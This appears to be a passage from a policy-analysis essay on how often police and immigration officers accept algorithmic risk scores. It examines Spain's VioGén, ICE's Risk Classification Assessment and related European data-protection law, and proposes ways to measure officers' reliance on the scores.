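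Officers could hedge their probabilities too, so the test needs to reward honest ones. One method is to charge a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a serious offence happens and 0 if it does not. An officer who believes the chance is *p* but states *q* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If he believes 0.45 and says so, his expected penalty is 0.2475. If he plays it down to 0.20, it rises to 0.31. The difference is small, so the reward would have to be large enough for officers to notice.

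Paying officers for correct ratings would also help, but their choices would depend on the payment rule. If officers were paid for each correct category, all errors would cost them the same, and the officer with the feud case should choose low or high. If he were paid for each correct answer to Durham's two questions, he should still choose moderate. An officer who knew only the base rates would choose moderate under either rule. If officers gave more moderate ratings in their normal work than when paid per correct answer, that would suggest hedging beyond what the form produces. Comparing ratings under the two payment rules would show how much the form contributes to the use of moderate.

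Other changes would target the separate motives for choosing the middle.

| Change to the exercise | Explanation tested | Result if the explanation is right | Result if evidence is merely weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ratings anonymous | Blame | More low ratings | No change |
| Remove the work that follows a high rating | Workload | More high ratings | No change |
| Ask what a moderate rating meant | "I don't know" | Many raters had no view | Most thought moderate likeliest |
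| Split "high" into "high" and "very high" | Compromise | More ratings in the top two combined | Same total as before |

Changing anonymity and workload separately is important because their effects can offset each other. If an officer is afraid to rate someone "low" and too busy to rate someone "high", removing only one pressure will move some moderate ratings in one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Changing both at once would show that stakes affect ratings, but not which stakes do.

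The British survey suggests that adding an "unsure" box would not be enough to identify officers who choose "moderate" to mean "I don't know", because people who want to save face may ignore it. A follow-up question worked better. Not knowing and having weak evidence differ partly in degree, since an officer with almost no information may both lack a view and correctly think that moderate is the best guess. Asking for probabilities first would help to separate officers who had estimated the odds from those who had not tried.

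Research on consumers suggests what adding categories might do. Sharpe, Staelin and Huber found in three studies that people bought larger soft drinks when the smallest size was removed or a new largest size was added. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people offered more options chose ones that were objectively more extreme. With several options near each end, the outer ones seemed less extreme. If risk ratings work in the same way, splitting the high category would lead officers to move people up from moderate even though their files had not changed.

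The new form would have to keep the same boundary between moderate and high. In Durham, for example, "high" could mean a serious offence and "very high" a serious offence that causes death or lasting injury. If the new label also led officers to read "high" as covering less serious offences, more people would end up in the top two categories for a reason unrelated to compromise.

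## When officers almost always accept the score

Police in most of Spain use a statistical tool called VioGén to grade the risk in domestic violence cases, and officers see its result before they confirm the grade. They reportedly keep that result in about 95 per cent of cases. This figure alone cannot support critics' conclusion that the software in effect makes the decision, because officers supply the answers used to calculate each score and may raise the result but not lower it.

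### From the questionnaire to police protection

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, following a 2004 law on men's violence against current or former female partners. It operates everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), the order that sets the current rules.

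When a woman reports an attack, an officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and completes a form. The 2019 version had 35 indicators, and the officer marked each one as present or absent, according to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an audit by the Eticas foundation, which had asked for the system's data without success. Some indicators are mostly matters of record, such as the criminal history and breaches of court orders listed in the police manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020). Others depend more on the officer's judgement, such as whether the man has shown signs of extreme jealousy.

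The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. In the fourth version of the form, which preceded the 2019 one, the total could range from 0 to about 77, and four cut points divided it into five levels. The lowest, *no apreciado*, often translated as "negligible", represented the general population's level of risk.

**VioGén's five levels before 2025**

| Level | Score on the fourth version of the form | Active cases, 2015 | Active cases, 2021 |
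|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | 68.1% | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 26.1% | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The developers set the lowest cut point so that few women who were attacked again would score below it, even if that meant many false alarms. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them. A woman's level therefore depends partly on how many women the police can protect.

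The share of active cases rated medium risk or above rose from 5.8 to 12.9 per cent between 2015 and 2021, although Eticas calls the distribution stable. The 2019 form, which added a separate calculation for the risk of homicide, probably contributed. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, says high-risk cases almost doubled when police switched to the new form.

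Each level comes with compulsory police measures. Under the current rules, a woman at low risk receives emergency numbers, safety advice and occasional contact from the police. At medium risk, officers also make random checks at her home and workplace. At high risk, they frequently monitor the man's movements and ask the prosecutor to have him tagged. A woman at extreme risk gets permanent in-person protection. The level also sets the deadline for the next assessment, from 72 hours at extreme risk to 60 or 90 days at low risk.

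Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they are not allowed to lower it. Eticas describes the same restriction in the system before 2025.

### Where the figure of 95 per cent comes from

AlgorithmWatch attributed the figure to "a 2014 study", which Eticas identifies as Zurita Bayona's. The figure does not seem to have started with the system's critics. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book about VioGén published by the ministry, lists Jorge Zurita Bayona among its collaborators.

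The 95 per cent figure has changed meaning as others have repeated it. Eticas introduces it with "our data show", although it cites Zurita Bayona, and later changes it from 95 per cent of cases to 95 per cent of officers. These claims are very different, because if every officer handled 20 cases and raised the score in one, officers would have kept 95 per cent of scores, but no officer would have accepted them all.

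In a New York Times investigation carried by The Star in 2024, Spanish officials said that police accepted the score about 95 per cent of the time. The article does not give the period or sample behind this figure. In January 2025, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) described the rate as the Times's own finding. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas.

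All these publications may therefore rest on a single count that is at least twelve years old. The officials may have been referring to a newer count, but none of the publications contains later data. The ministry issued new protocols in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so even an accurate figure for 2014 is weak evidence of what officers do now.

### What keeping the score can mean

An officer who completes the form puts much of what he knows into the score. HART drew only on existing records, but in Spain the officer decides whether the jealousy was extreme and whether the threats have escalated, and the software adds up his answers. His overall impression and the score will often match, but they are not independent judgements. An officer who is convinced that a woman is in danger may also mark a doubtful indicator as present, which influences the score before he sees it and can override it.

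The rule against lowering scores also pushes up the acceptance rate, because an officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it. In Durham, officers agreed with HART in 56 per cent of cases, rated the person higher than HART did in 17 per cent, and rated them lower in 27 per cent. Under Spain's rule, the same officers could have changed HART's rating only in the 17 per cent, so they would have been recorded as keeping it in 83 per cent of cases, even if none of them had deferred to it.

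The rule probably hides less disagreement in Spain, because 68 per cent of active cases in 2015 were already at the negligible level and could not have been lowered. Suppose that officers kept 95 per cent of scores, but would have lowered one in ten of those above the negligible level if the rules had let them. The acceptance rate would then still have been about 92 per cent.

Officers may also accept the score because they lack time. A police union told the New York Times that officers in many provinces were "overwhelmed", and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a score takes thought and creates compulsory work, often for colleagues. Eticas, citing a 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza, reports that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. This fits the explanation, but it does not show how many scores officers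 would have changed with more time.

An officer may also defer to the software, either because he trusts it more than his own doubts or because he never forms a view of his own. Sanz Gallardo argues that the score works as an anchor, a first value that affects how the officer interprets everything else. Anchoring is a well-known effect, but her evidence that it happens with VioGén is the 95 per cent figure itself, and officers who agreed with the software for good reasons would produce the same figure.

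Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. The New York Times found that the police had not interviewed the neighbours, who had heard her screams, and that Hemid had been tired and wanted to end her interview. The officer may have deferred to the score, but he may also have had too little information to question it.

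The evidence best supports a mixture of these explanations. The rules certainly keep some disagreement out of the record, and the officers' role in completing the form makes a good deal of agreement likely. Workload and deference probably increase agreement further, but nobody can work out from the acceptance rate how much each contributes. Measuring that would require experiments in which some officers decide without the score.

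A change rate of 5 per cent may also matter more than it seems, because only 5.8 per cent of active cases were at medium or above in 2015. If officers were raising 5 per cent of scores at about that time, mostly to medium or higher, then many of the women with substantial police protection had it because an officer raised their score. The changes made little practical difference if most were from negligible to low. The published figure does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

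According to an unconfirmed figure, prison staff in Catalonia change about 3 per cent of the results of RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk. This rate is comparable with VioGén's only if prison staff can change results in the same directions as police officers and play a similar part in producing them. Prison staff usually have much longer to get to know a prisoner than a police officer has with a victim, so a low rate among prison staff would suggest that more time with the person does not by itself lead to many overrides.

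### The 98 killings

The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whom a partner or former partner had killed after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them (56 per cent) at negligible or low risk. The ministry declined to disclose the scores of the 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. Sanz Gallardo mistakenly gives the total as 247 instead of 98, which would reduce the share to 22 per cent.

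The 56 per cent figure is a poor measure of VioGén's error rate, because VioGén rated most women negligible or low. In 2024, 83 per cent of active cases were at those two levels. If the levels had nothing to do with danger, we would expect about 81 of the 98 women to have been rated negligible or low, compared with the actual 55. On these figures, women at medium risk or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women at the two lower levels.

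This comparison is rough because the reports appeared between 2010 and 2022, when the lower levels were often even larger, and because active cases include women whose level has changed since they first reported. But it shows that VioGén can have some ability to identify danger and still rate most of the women who are later killed as low risk.

The survival rate among women with low scores can be just as misleading. The ministry says that about 0.03 per cent of 814,000 reported victims have been killed after an assessment. If 56 per cent of the 247 women killed had negligible or low scores, and 83 per cent of all victims did, then about one in 5,000 women with those scores was killed. By that measure, VioGén's negligible and low ratings would be right about 99.98 per cent of the time, but about 99.97 per cent of all reported victims survived.

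A sample of killings also leaves out the cases where protection worked. If police guard a woman at extreme risk and prevent her partner from killing her, she is not among the 98, so her case can't count in favour of her rating. The ministry also objected that some of the men killed more than a year after the first assessment, and that in other cases the killer was not the partner the police had assessed.

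Even VioGén's homicide scale, which was built to predict killings, produces mostly false alarms. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues estimate that about 16 women a year are killed after reporting their partner, and that the scale would identify at most 13 of them. But in 2024 there were on average nearly 11,000 cases flagged as "special relevance", so at most about one in 840 would end in a killing within a year. Martinez and colleagues ask what the police and courts should do about the rest, since nobody could justify jailing thousands of men to prevent one murder, and extra police protection needs staff.

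VioGén's main score predicts new violence of any kind, which is much more common than killing. According to the ministry, about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These rates are better evidence about the score than the killings are, although they leave out attacks that women did not report. To judge how well VioGén separates the levels, we would also need the rates for medium, high and extreme risk, which the New York Times article does not give.

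A low rating on file may have come from officers rather than the software. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which Spain's National High Court held the ministry liable for the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and officers had changed it to negligible without further inquiries. This may be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her near Seville in 2016 and whose family won a verdict against the state in 2020. The New York Times reports that VioGén itself rated her risk as negligible. If the two accounts concern the same woman, the newspaper attributed the officers' rating to the software.

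The judgment also casts doubt on one explanation for the 95 per cent figure. If officers were able to lower scores in those years, whether or not the rules allowed it, a ban on lowering them cannot explain why officers left so many unchanged.

### The 2025 overhaul

VioGén 2, which took effect on 30 June 2025, has four risk levels instead of five. The Ministerio del Interior abolished the negligible level, acknowledging that the label, which meant no noticeable risk, did not match the attacks, some of them serious, that women at that level later suffered. For follow-up, VioGén 2 divides the low level according to whether a court order is in force.

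Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as expanding human oversight and restoring officers' ability to make a fuller judgement. Officers must now collect more information, and the new protocol states that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not he agrees with the system. But as before, an officer who disagrees with the score can only raise the risk level. The ministry calls VioGén "semi-actuarial" because professionals can modify its result. When an officer thinks a score is too high, however, the tool fits the ministry's definition of "actuarial", because he cannot lower it.

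Officers have some discretion to reduce protection in other ways. They can close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. Before doing so, they must have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the first court hearing.

An officer can also disagree with the score without overriding it. The protocol lets him leave the level at low and add protective measures of his own. He can also redo the form as often as necessary until the police file goes to court, within a limit of 72 hours. This is meant for replacing "don't know" answers with facts, but an officer who distrusts a result could also use it to reconsider his answers. Only the last version counts, so an override rate based on it would miss the change.

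Comparisons with earlier years will be difficult because raising a woman's risk level from negligible to low used to count as a change, and that step no longer exists in VioGén 2. If many past changes were like this, the acceptance rate will rise even if officers use their own judgment as much as before.

### When the law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token human check does not exempt a decision from the article. The person checking must have the authority and competence to change the result, and if they routinely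 apply a profile without influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

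SCHUFA comes closest to treating an override rate as legal evidence, because whether the score counted as the decision depended partly on how often people followed it. Only the rate for poor scores was relevant, since a bank could still refuse someone with a good score for other reasons. For a woman denied protection in Spain, the equivalent would be the share of negligible and low scores that officers left unchanged. An overall rate of 95 per cent also includes women who received high scores and the protection that came with them.

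VioGén falls mainly under the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers personal data that police use to prevent or investigate crime. The 2025 protocol applies the Spanish law that implements the directive, and the GDPR only where relevant. Article 11 of the directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The wording is so similar to Article 22 of the GDPR that a court might follow SCHUFA, but that judgment interpreted only the GDPR.

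The man's argument differs from the woman's. If VioGén gives a high score, police must monitor his movements, and no officer may lower the level, however wrong it seems. Under the data protection authorities' test, the officer lacks the authority to change the result in the man's favour. The ministry could reply that the process was never solely automated, because an officer chose the answers that produced the score. This dispute would not depend on the override rate, because officers may only keep a high score or raise it.

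Eticas has tried to use the 95 per cent figure in a similar way. Spanish administrative law requires supervision and, where appropriate, an audit of public decisions made without human involvement. The foundation accepts that this rule does not cover VioGén, but argues that the law should also require independent audits of systems whose results people so rarely change. This is a reasonable case for changing the law, and it does not require proving that each officer deferred to the score.

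In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The test covers both ordinary data processing and law enforcement. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful. The Act sets no minimum override rate, but its list of considerations is open, so a court or regulator could consider how often an officer overrides the score, along with the officer's training, time and authority.

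The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems, regardless of whether a particular decision was automated. Its high-risk category includes systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses of this kind, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

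Article 14 does not mention how often people should override a system. The powers it lists could still cause difficulty for VioGén, because officers can override the system in only one direction. However, the article requires oversight only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the ministry could defend the restriction as a precaution against leaving women unprotected. It might also deny that VioGén is an AI system, since the 2025 protocol stresses that the software does not learn and that its cut points do not change in use. Sanz Gallardo treats the system as AI, but the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and it is debatable whether adding up fixed weights qualifies.

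None of these laws treats an override rate, whether low or high, as proof of whether human involvement is real. Officers could meet a numerical target by changing scores at random. They could also read every file carefully and rarely find a reason to disagree.

Oswald and colleagues proposed a checklist for police algorithms called ALGO-CARE. Under its first item, "advisory", a force has to consider whether it uses the algorithm's assessments only as advice and whether a human officer keeps the discretion to decide. The checklist is not legally binding. VioGén meets this criterion in part, since officers can raise a score but not lower it. Officers may also have discretion without using it. If Spanish officers have relevant extra information as often as Oswald and colleagues expected custody officers to have it, a change rate of 5 per cent would be a reason to investigate.

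Better records would make such an investigation possible. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* recommends that officers add a written professional opinion to each score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the system's. In VioGén, the officer could enter a risk level first, and the police could then protect the woman according to the officer's level or the system's, whichever is higher. That would preserve the precaution in the current rule and also record when the officer thought the score was too high.

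## Recorded dissent in US immigration detention

Unlike Spanish police, who can only raise VioGén's result, staff at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could override their risk tool in either direction if they wrote down why. They did so mostly to detain people. ICE then changed the tool to match its staff's decisions more closely, and recorded disagreement fell.

### From arrest to custody decision

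ICE detains people whom the US government is trying to deport. Since January 2013, its staff nationwide have used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help decide whom to hold or release while their cases continue. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring rules from documents they obtained by suing the government.

An officer enters the person's criminal record, immigration history and grounds for deportation, then asks a set list of interview questions. The RCA checks for vulnerabilities, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and for legal grounds that make detention compulsory. It then produces two scores. The security score measures danger to the public, mostly from the criminal record. The flight score measures the risk that the person will disappear, and originally took account of factors such as family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer.

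Each score becomes a level of low, medium or high, and a set of rules turns the two levels into one of four recommendations:

- release the person;
- detain the person, but allow release on payment of a bond;
- detain the person without bond;
- leave the decision to a supervisor.

The officer records whether he agrees with the recommendation and gives reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision.

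The Obama administration hoped that the RCA would lead staff to detain fewer people. Agreeing with it took less work than disagreeing, because staff had to explain their decision in writing only when they disagreed. But supervisors were instructed in training materials to override the RCA when it conflicted with local policy on detention and bond. Officials also acknowledged that the tool left out relevant facts, such as threats to national security and how long someone had lived in the country lawfully. Supervisors could therefore have overridden it for reasons unrelated to their own attitudes.

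In early versions of ICE's tool, people with medium ratings on both scales got no recommendation, and the supervisor decided. By February 2015, the tool recommended detention without bond for the same ratings. Durham's officers put most suspects in the middle category, but ICE staff often had no recommendation to agree or disagree with when someone received a middle rating.

Referrals of this kind can hide disagreement. Suppose the RCA recommends releasing 100 people and supervisors detain 40 of them. If ICE changes the rules so that the RCA refers those 40 to supervisors instead of recommending release, and supervisors still detain them, the override rate falls from 40 per cent to zero even though the same people are detained.

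Some agreement also does not reflect an officer's judgement, because the law requires detention. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that about 18 per cent of people in ICE custody were held under a section of immigration law that requires detention, and that almost 55 per cent were in fast-track procedures with no scheduled hearing before an immigration judge.

### Objections to low and high ratings

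Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the RCA. They use "dissent" for objections by officers and supervisors, but say they mainly mean supervisors' overrides. An officer's objection does not always lead to an override, because the supervisor may still follow the tool.

They looked most closely at version 2.3, which ICE used around the 2012 presidential election and in the following year, and version 6.3, which it used in the run-up to the 2016 election.

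**Dissent from the RCA's security ratings**

| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent from low ratings | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent from high ratings | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part of the gap that the statistical model explains | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Unexplained part | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Low ratings as a share of low and high ratings | 70% | 34% |
| Dissent from low and high ratings combined | 28% | 8% |

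The last two rows are calculated from the averages in the paper, and the others are Koulish and Calvo's results. A caption in the paper swaps two of the dissent rates, which gives smaller gaps of 12 and 16 points. Staff objected to low ratings nearly twice as often as to high ones under version 2.3, and about twelve times as often under version 6.3.

These rates do not show what the staff wanted instead. Someone with a low security rating could still get a detention recommendation because of a high flight rating, so staff could have objected in favour of release, but they seldom did. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that officers overrode well over half of recommendations to release but virtually never overrode recommendations to detain. By contrast, judges in one criminal bail setting that he cites overrode more than half of detention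 recommendations and 12 per cent of release recommendations.

Hausman's "well over half" is compatible with a dissent rate of 20.3 per cent, because version 6.3 recommended release only for people rated low on both the security and flight scales. If a third of those with a low security rating were also rated low on flight, and staff rejected six in ten of the release recommendations, they would have dissented from about 20 per cent of low security ratings.

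Some objections to high ratings may also have been requests for tougher treatment. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, report that the RCA at first recommended bond even for people rated high on both scales. A supervisor who wanted to hold such a person without bond had to dissent. ICE had removed the bond recommendation by the time it introduced version 6.3, which may help explain why dissent from high ratings almost disappeared.

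Combined dissent from low and high ratings fell from about 28 to 8 per cent between the two versions, partly because the RCA gave fewer low ratings, which staff disputed most. If staff had disputed each kind of rating as often as before, dissent would still have fallen to about 23 per cent. The change in the mix of ratings accounts for a quarter to a third of the fall, depending on the order of the calculation.

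### Splitting the gap into two parts

Koulish and Calvo wanted to separate the effect of harsher attitudes towards people with low ratings from the effect of other differences between the cases. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps. As an invented example, suppose staff object more often in large offices, and that half of the low ratings but only a fifth of the high ratings come from large offices.

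| | Small offices | Large offices | All offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to low ratings | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Objections to high ratings | 10% | 20% | 12% |

The gap is 13 points. If half of the high ratings had come from large offices too, staff would have objected to 15 per cent of them instead of 12. The difference in offices therefore explains 3 points, and the other 10 remain unexplained. In general,

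gap = (*x*ₗ − *x*ₕ) × *b*ₕ + (*b*ₗ − *b*ₕ) × *x*ₗ

where *x* stands for the average characteristics of the cases, *b* for how strongly each characteristic affects dissent, and the subscripts for low and high ratings. The first term is the explained part and the second the unexplained part.

Koulish and Calvo's model uses the person's flight rating, the office, its caseload and mix of ratings, and the number of days to the nearest presidential election. The model explains about two-thirds of the gap under version 2.3 but less than half under version 6.3. The unexplained part, which Koulish and Calvo call "punitive bias", roughly doubled from 4.7 to 9.9 points, although they caution that differences between the two samples prevent a direct comparison.

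The term implies more than the method can establish. The unexplained part includes the effect of everything missing from the model, such as details of the person's record and local policies that supervisors were supposed to follow. The method also treats equal dissent from low and high ratings as the neutral standard. If the RCA gave many dangerous people a low rating but few harmless people a high one, an impartial officer would object to low ratings more often. Checking this would require knowing how many people with each rating absconded or committed crimes after release, and the study has no such data.

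The size of the unexplained part also depends on the baseline. The calculation above adjusts the high ratings to have the same mix of offices as the low ones. Adjusting the low ratings to match the high ones instead would explain 6 points of the gap and leave 7 unexplained.

The contributions of individual characteristics are even less certain. Under version 2.3, the number of people with a high flight rating in an office appears to reduce the gap by 33 points, while the number with a low security rating appears to increase it by 45. The two counts were almost perfectly correlated (0.998), so the model could not reliably separate their effects.

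### Changes in dissent under an unchanged tool

Each version of the tool always gave the same recommendation for the same record, so changes in dissent while a version was in use must have come from the staff, their working conditions or the people they were assessing.

Under version 2.3, officers' dissent fell from 30 per cent to a little over 15 in the year after the 2012 election. They may have got used to the RCA. Familiarity cannot explain the rise under version 6.3, from about 4 per cent to almost 14 as the 2016 election approached. Koulish and Calvo attribute much of this rise to the election. But offices also became busier as the election drew closer (the correlation between the number of days left and the number of cases in an office was −0.85), so the two effects are hard to separate.

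Dissent rose more suddenly after the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president on Monday 26 September 2016. In the 44 days around that date, staff dissented from 1,319 of 5,060 low security ratings, or 26 per cent. They dissented from 43.5 per cent on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1 per cent on the Wednesday.

With an average of about 115 low ratings a day, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a jump. The endorsement may not have been the only cause, because Trump and Hillary Clinton held their first televised debate on the same Monday evening. But neither event could have made the people in custody more dangerous, and ICE is unlikely to have arrested a very different group of people that week.

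Koulish and Calvo also used their decomposition to estimate the effect of the endorsement, and attributed 4.6 points of the gap to it. This estimate is weaker evidence than the daily rates because it rests on an average dissent rate of 7.4 per cent for low ratings, which contradicts the 26 per cent they report for the same 44 days. The 26 per cent figure fits better with the average of 20.3 per cent for version 6.3 as a whole. The standard errors also imply about 10,800 low ratings, twice the stated number, so the calculation may have used the wrong cases.

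Koulish and Evans found a similar pattern in the New York City area the next year, still under version 6.3. The override rate for people with a low security rating rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May. The new administration had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's record or risk. Officers were also arresting more low-risk people, so the cases had changed as well as the instructions.

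### Editing the tool to reduce overrides

ICE treated overrides as a sign that something was wrong with the RCA. According to Koulish and Evans, the agency has said that it evaluates the tool by how often officers override its recommendations. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that it was changing the RCA to more closely match the decisions staff were already making, so that supervisors would need to override it less often.

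The agency could do this by changing the points for each fact about a person, the severity rating of each offence, the cutoffs between levels, or the recommendation for each pair of levels. Most of the 19 versions differed little, but three sets of changes had large effects.

| From | Main changes | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | First version, tested in Baltimore and Washington | Release, detention with bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor |
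| January 2014 | More weight on criminal records, so fewer low security ratings | The same four |
| February 2015 | Date of entry replaces most flight factors; no more bond | Release (only if low on both scales), detention without bond, or referral |
| June 2017 | No more release; fewer referrals | Detention or referral |

Some offences moved up a category. Drug possession, for example, had counted as a minor offence but later led to a medium security rating and, from 2015, to a recommendation of detention without bond. But in February 2015, ICE stopped counting most traffic offences towards the security score. Until then, two such offences within five years had been enough for a medium rating.

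ICE made the 2015 changes partly to reduce overrides and partly to match the flight score to the enforcement priorities President Obama had announced in November 2014. People who had entered the country after 1 January 2014 could no longer get a low flight rating, even if they had relatives, a permanent address and a lawyer. After the changes, the score largely measured whether someone was a priority for deportation.

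The two versions of Koulish and Calvo's study give this editing different weight. The 2019 working paper focuses on caseloads and elections, and its main evidence that dissent led to edits is the January 2014 memo and similar documents. *The Human Factor*, the journal article (Koulish and Calvo 2021), reports as a result that larger gaps between dissent from low ratings and dissent from high ratings led to more punitive scoring. Such a pattern would be difficult to establish statistically with so few major edits. The memo is stronger evidence because ICE stated its own reason for the change in it.

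Editing a tool to match its users' decisions could improve its forecasts if the users know something the tool leaves out. To test this, ICE would have had to compare the old and new scores with what people did after release. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors, their weights and the later changes, but the government released no documents showing where any of these came from. In February 2015, a year after the edit meant to reduce overrides, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), which audits ICE's parent department, described the RCA as "not effective in determining which aliens to release". Agreement between staff and the RCA had risen by then, but there is no evidence that its forecasts had improved.

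### The end of release recommendations

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the RCA's possible recommendations. It also made the tool refer people to supervisors two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman compared decisions made just before and just after that date. If nothing else affecting detention changed at the same time, a sudden drop in releases must be due to the new version. He found that releases, including those on bond, fell by about half, from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

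The RCA was now making many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone. Counting officers' objections alone would therefore overstate how often people were released against the RCA's recommendations.

Removing the recommendations to release, together with the cut in referrals, halved the number of releases, even though staff had rejected most of those recommendations. Some people had evidently been released only because of the recommendation or the referral. Staff can therefore rely considerably on a tool even when they often override it.

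The new version also made high agreement almost certain. Only about 5 in every 100 decisions were now releases, while the RCA recommended detention in more than 90. Even if every release had overridden a recommendation to detain, staff would have followed at least 94 per cent of those recommendations. That rate is close to the 95 per cent reported for VioGén, but ICE reached it by withdrawing the advice its staff had rejected most often.

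Hausman could not tell how much of the fall in releases was due to the new recommendations and how much to changes in the flight scores. His data did not include nationality or race. He suggests that ICE officers may follow recommendations to detain so closely because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. His study is one of several natural experiments on whether a risk score changes decisions.

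In Koulish and Evans's data from the New York City area, ICE released between 50 and 70 per cent of people with low ratings on both scales before February 2015. The share fell to between 30 and 40 per cent in 2015, and to less than 5 per cent under the versions introduced from June 2017. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over these practices argued that the share of people released should have risen after 2017, because more of those arrested met ICE's own criteria for release (The Intercept, 2020).

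### Missing assessments and missing reasons

HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises another Inspector General report on the RCA, published in June 2024. In the 2022 and 2023 financial years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the RCA had recommended detaining, or about 3.5 per cent. Nearly all of them had a high flight rating, but only 328 had a high security rating.

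The inspectors examined the written reasons for 266 of these releases and judged 190 of them (71 per cent) insufficient. ICE had required explanations since the RCA began, but most of these would not help a reader tell whether the officer had information the tool did not use, applied a local policy or made a mistake.

In the 2023 financial year, ICE detained 244,376 people and failed to assess a third of them. Offices in New York and Newark completed all required assessments, while Houston completed 31 per cent and Denver 25 per cent. Officers in places with low completion rates, such as Houston, told the inspectors that each field office could "do things their way". Without an assessment there is no recommendation to override, so an office that largely ignores the RCA can have very few recorded overrides.

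## How to test whether a score changes decisions

Measuring reliance on a score requires comparing how often officers agree with the tool when they see its score and when they don't, using the same tool and similar staff and cases. Neither available figure does this, because the 56 per cent agreement in Durham's blind comparison comes only from officers who never saw a score, and the 95 per cent reported for VioGén has no blind comparison.

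### Agreement with the score hidden and shown

With both figures, reliance can be calculated as

reliance = agreement with the score shown − agreement with the score hidden

Suppose officers match the tool in 56 per cent of cases when the score is hidden and 80 per cent when they can see it. Reliance is the difference, 24 percentage points. Without the score, officers would have disagreed with the tool in 44 of every 100 cases. If no officer moved away from a rating that already matched the tool, officers switched to the tool's category in 24 of those 44 cases and kept their own view in the other 20.

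Some officers may distrust the tool enough to move away from it. If officers did so in five cases, they must have switched towards it in 29 to reach the same 80 per cent agreement. At most, they could have switched towards it in all 44 disagreements and away from it in 20 of the 56 matches, changing 64 ratings. The difference of 24 between 56 and 80 matches is therefore the smallest number of ratings the score could have changed.

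The formula also misses cases where an officer changes a rating only part of the way toward the score. An officer who would have rated a suspect low, but writes "moderate" after seeing a high forecast, has responded to the score even though the rating still differs from it.

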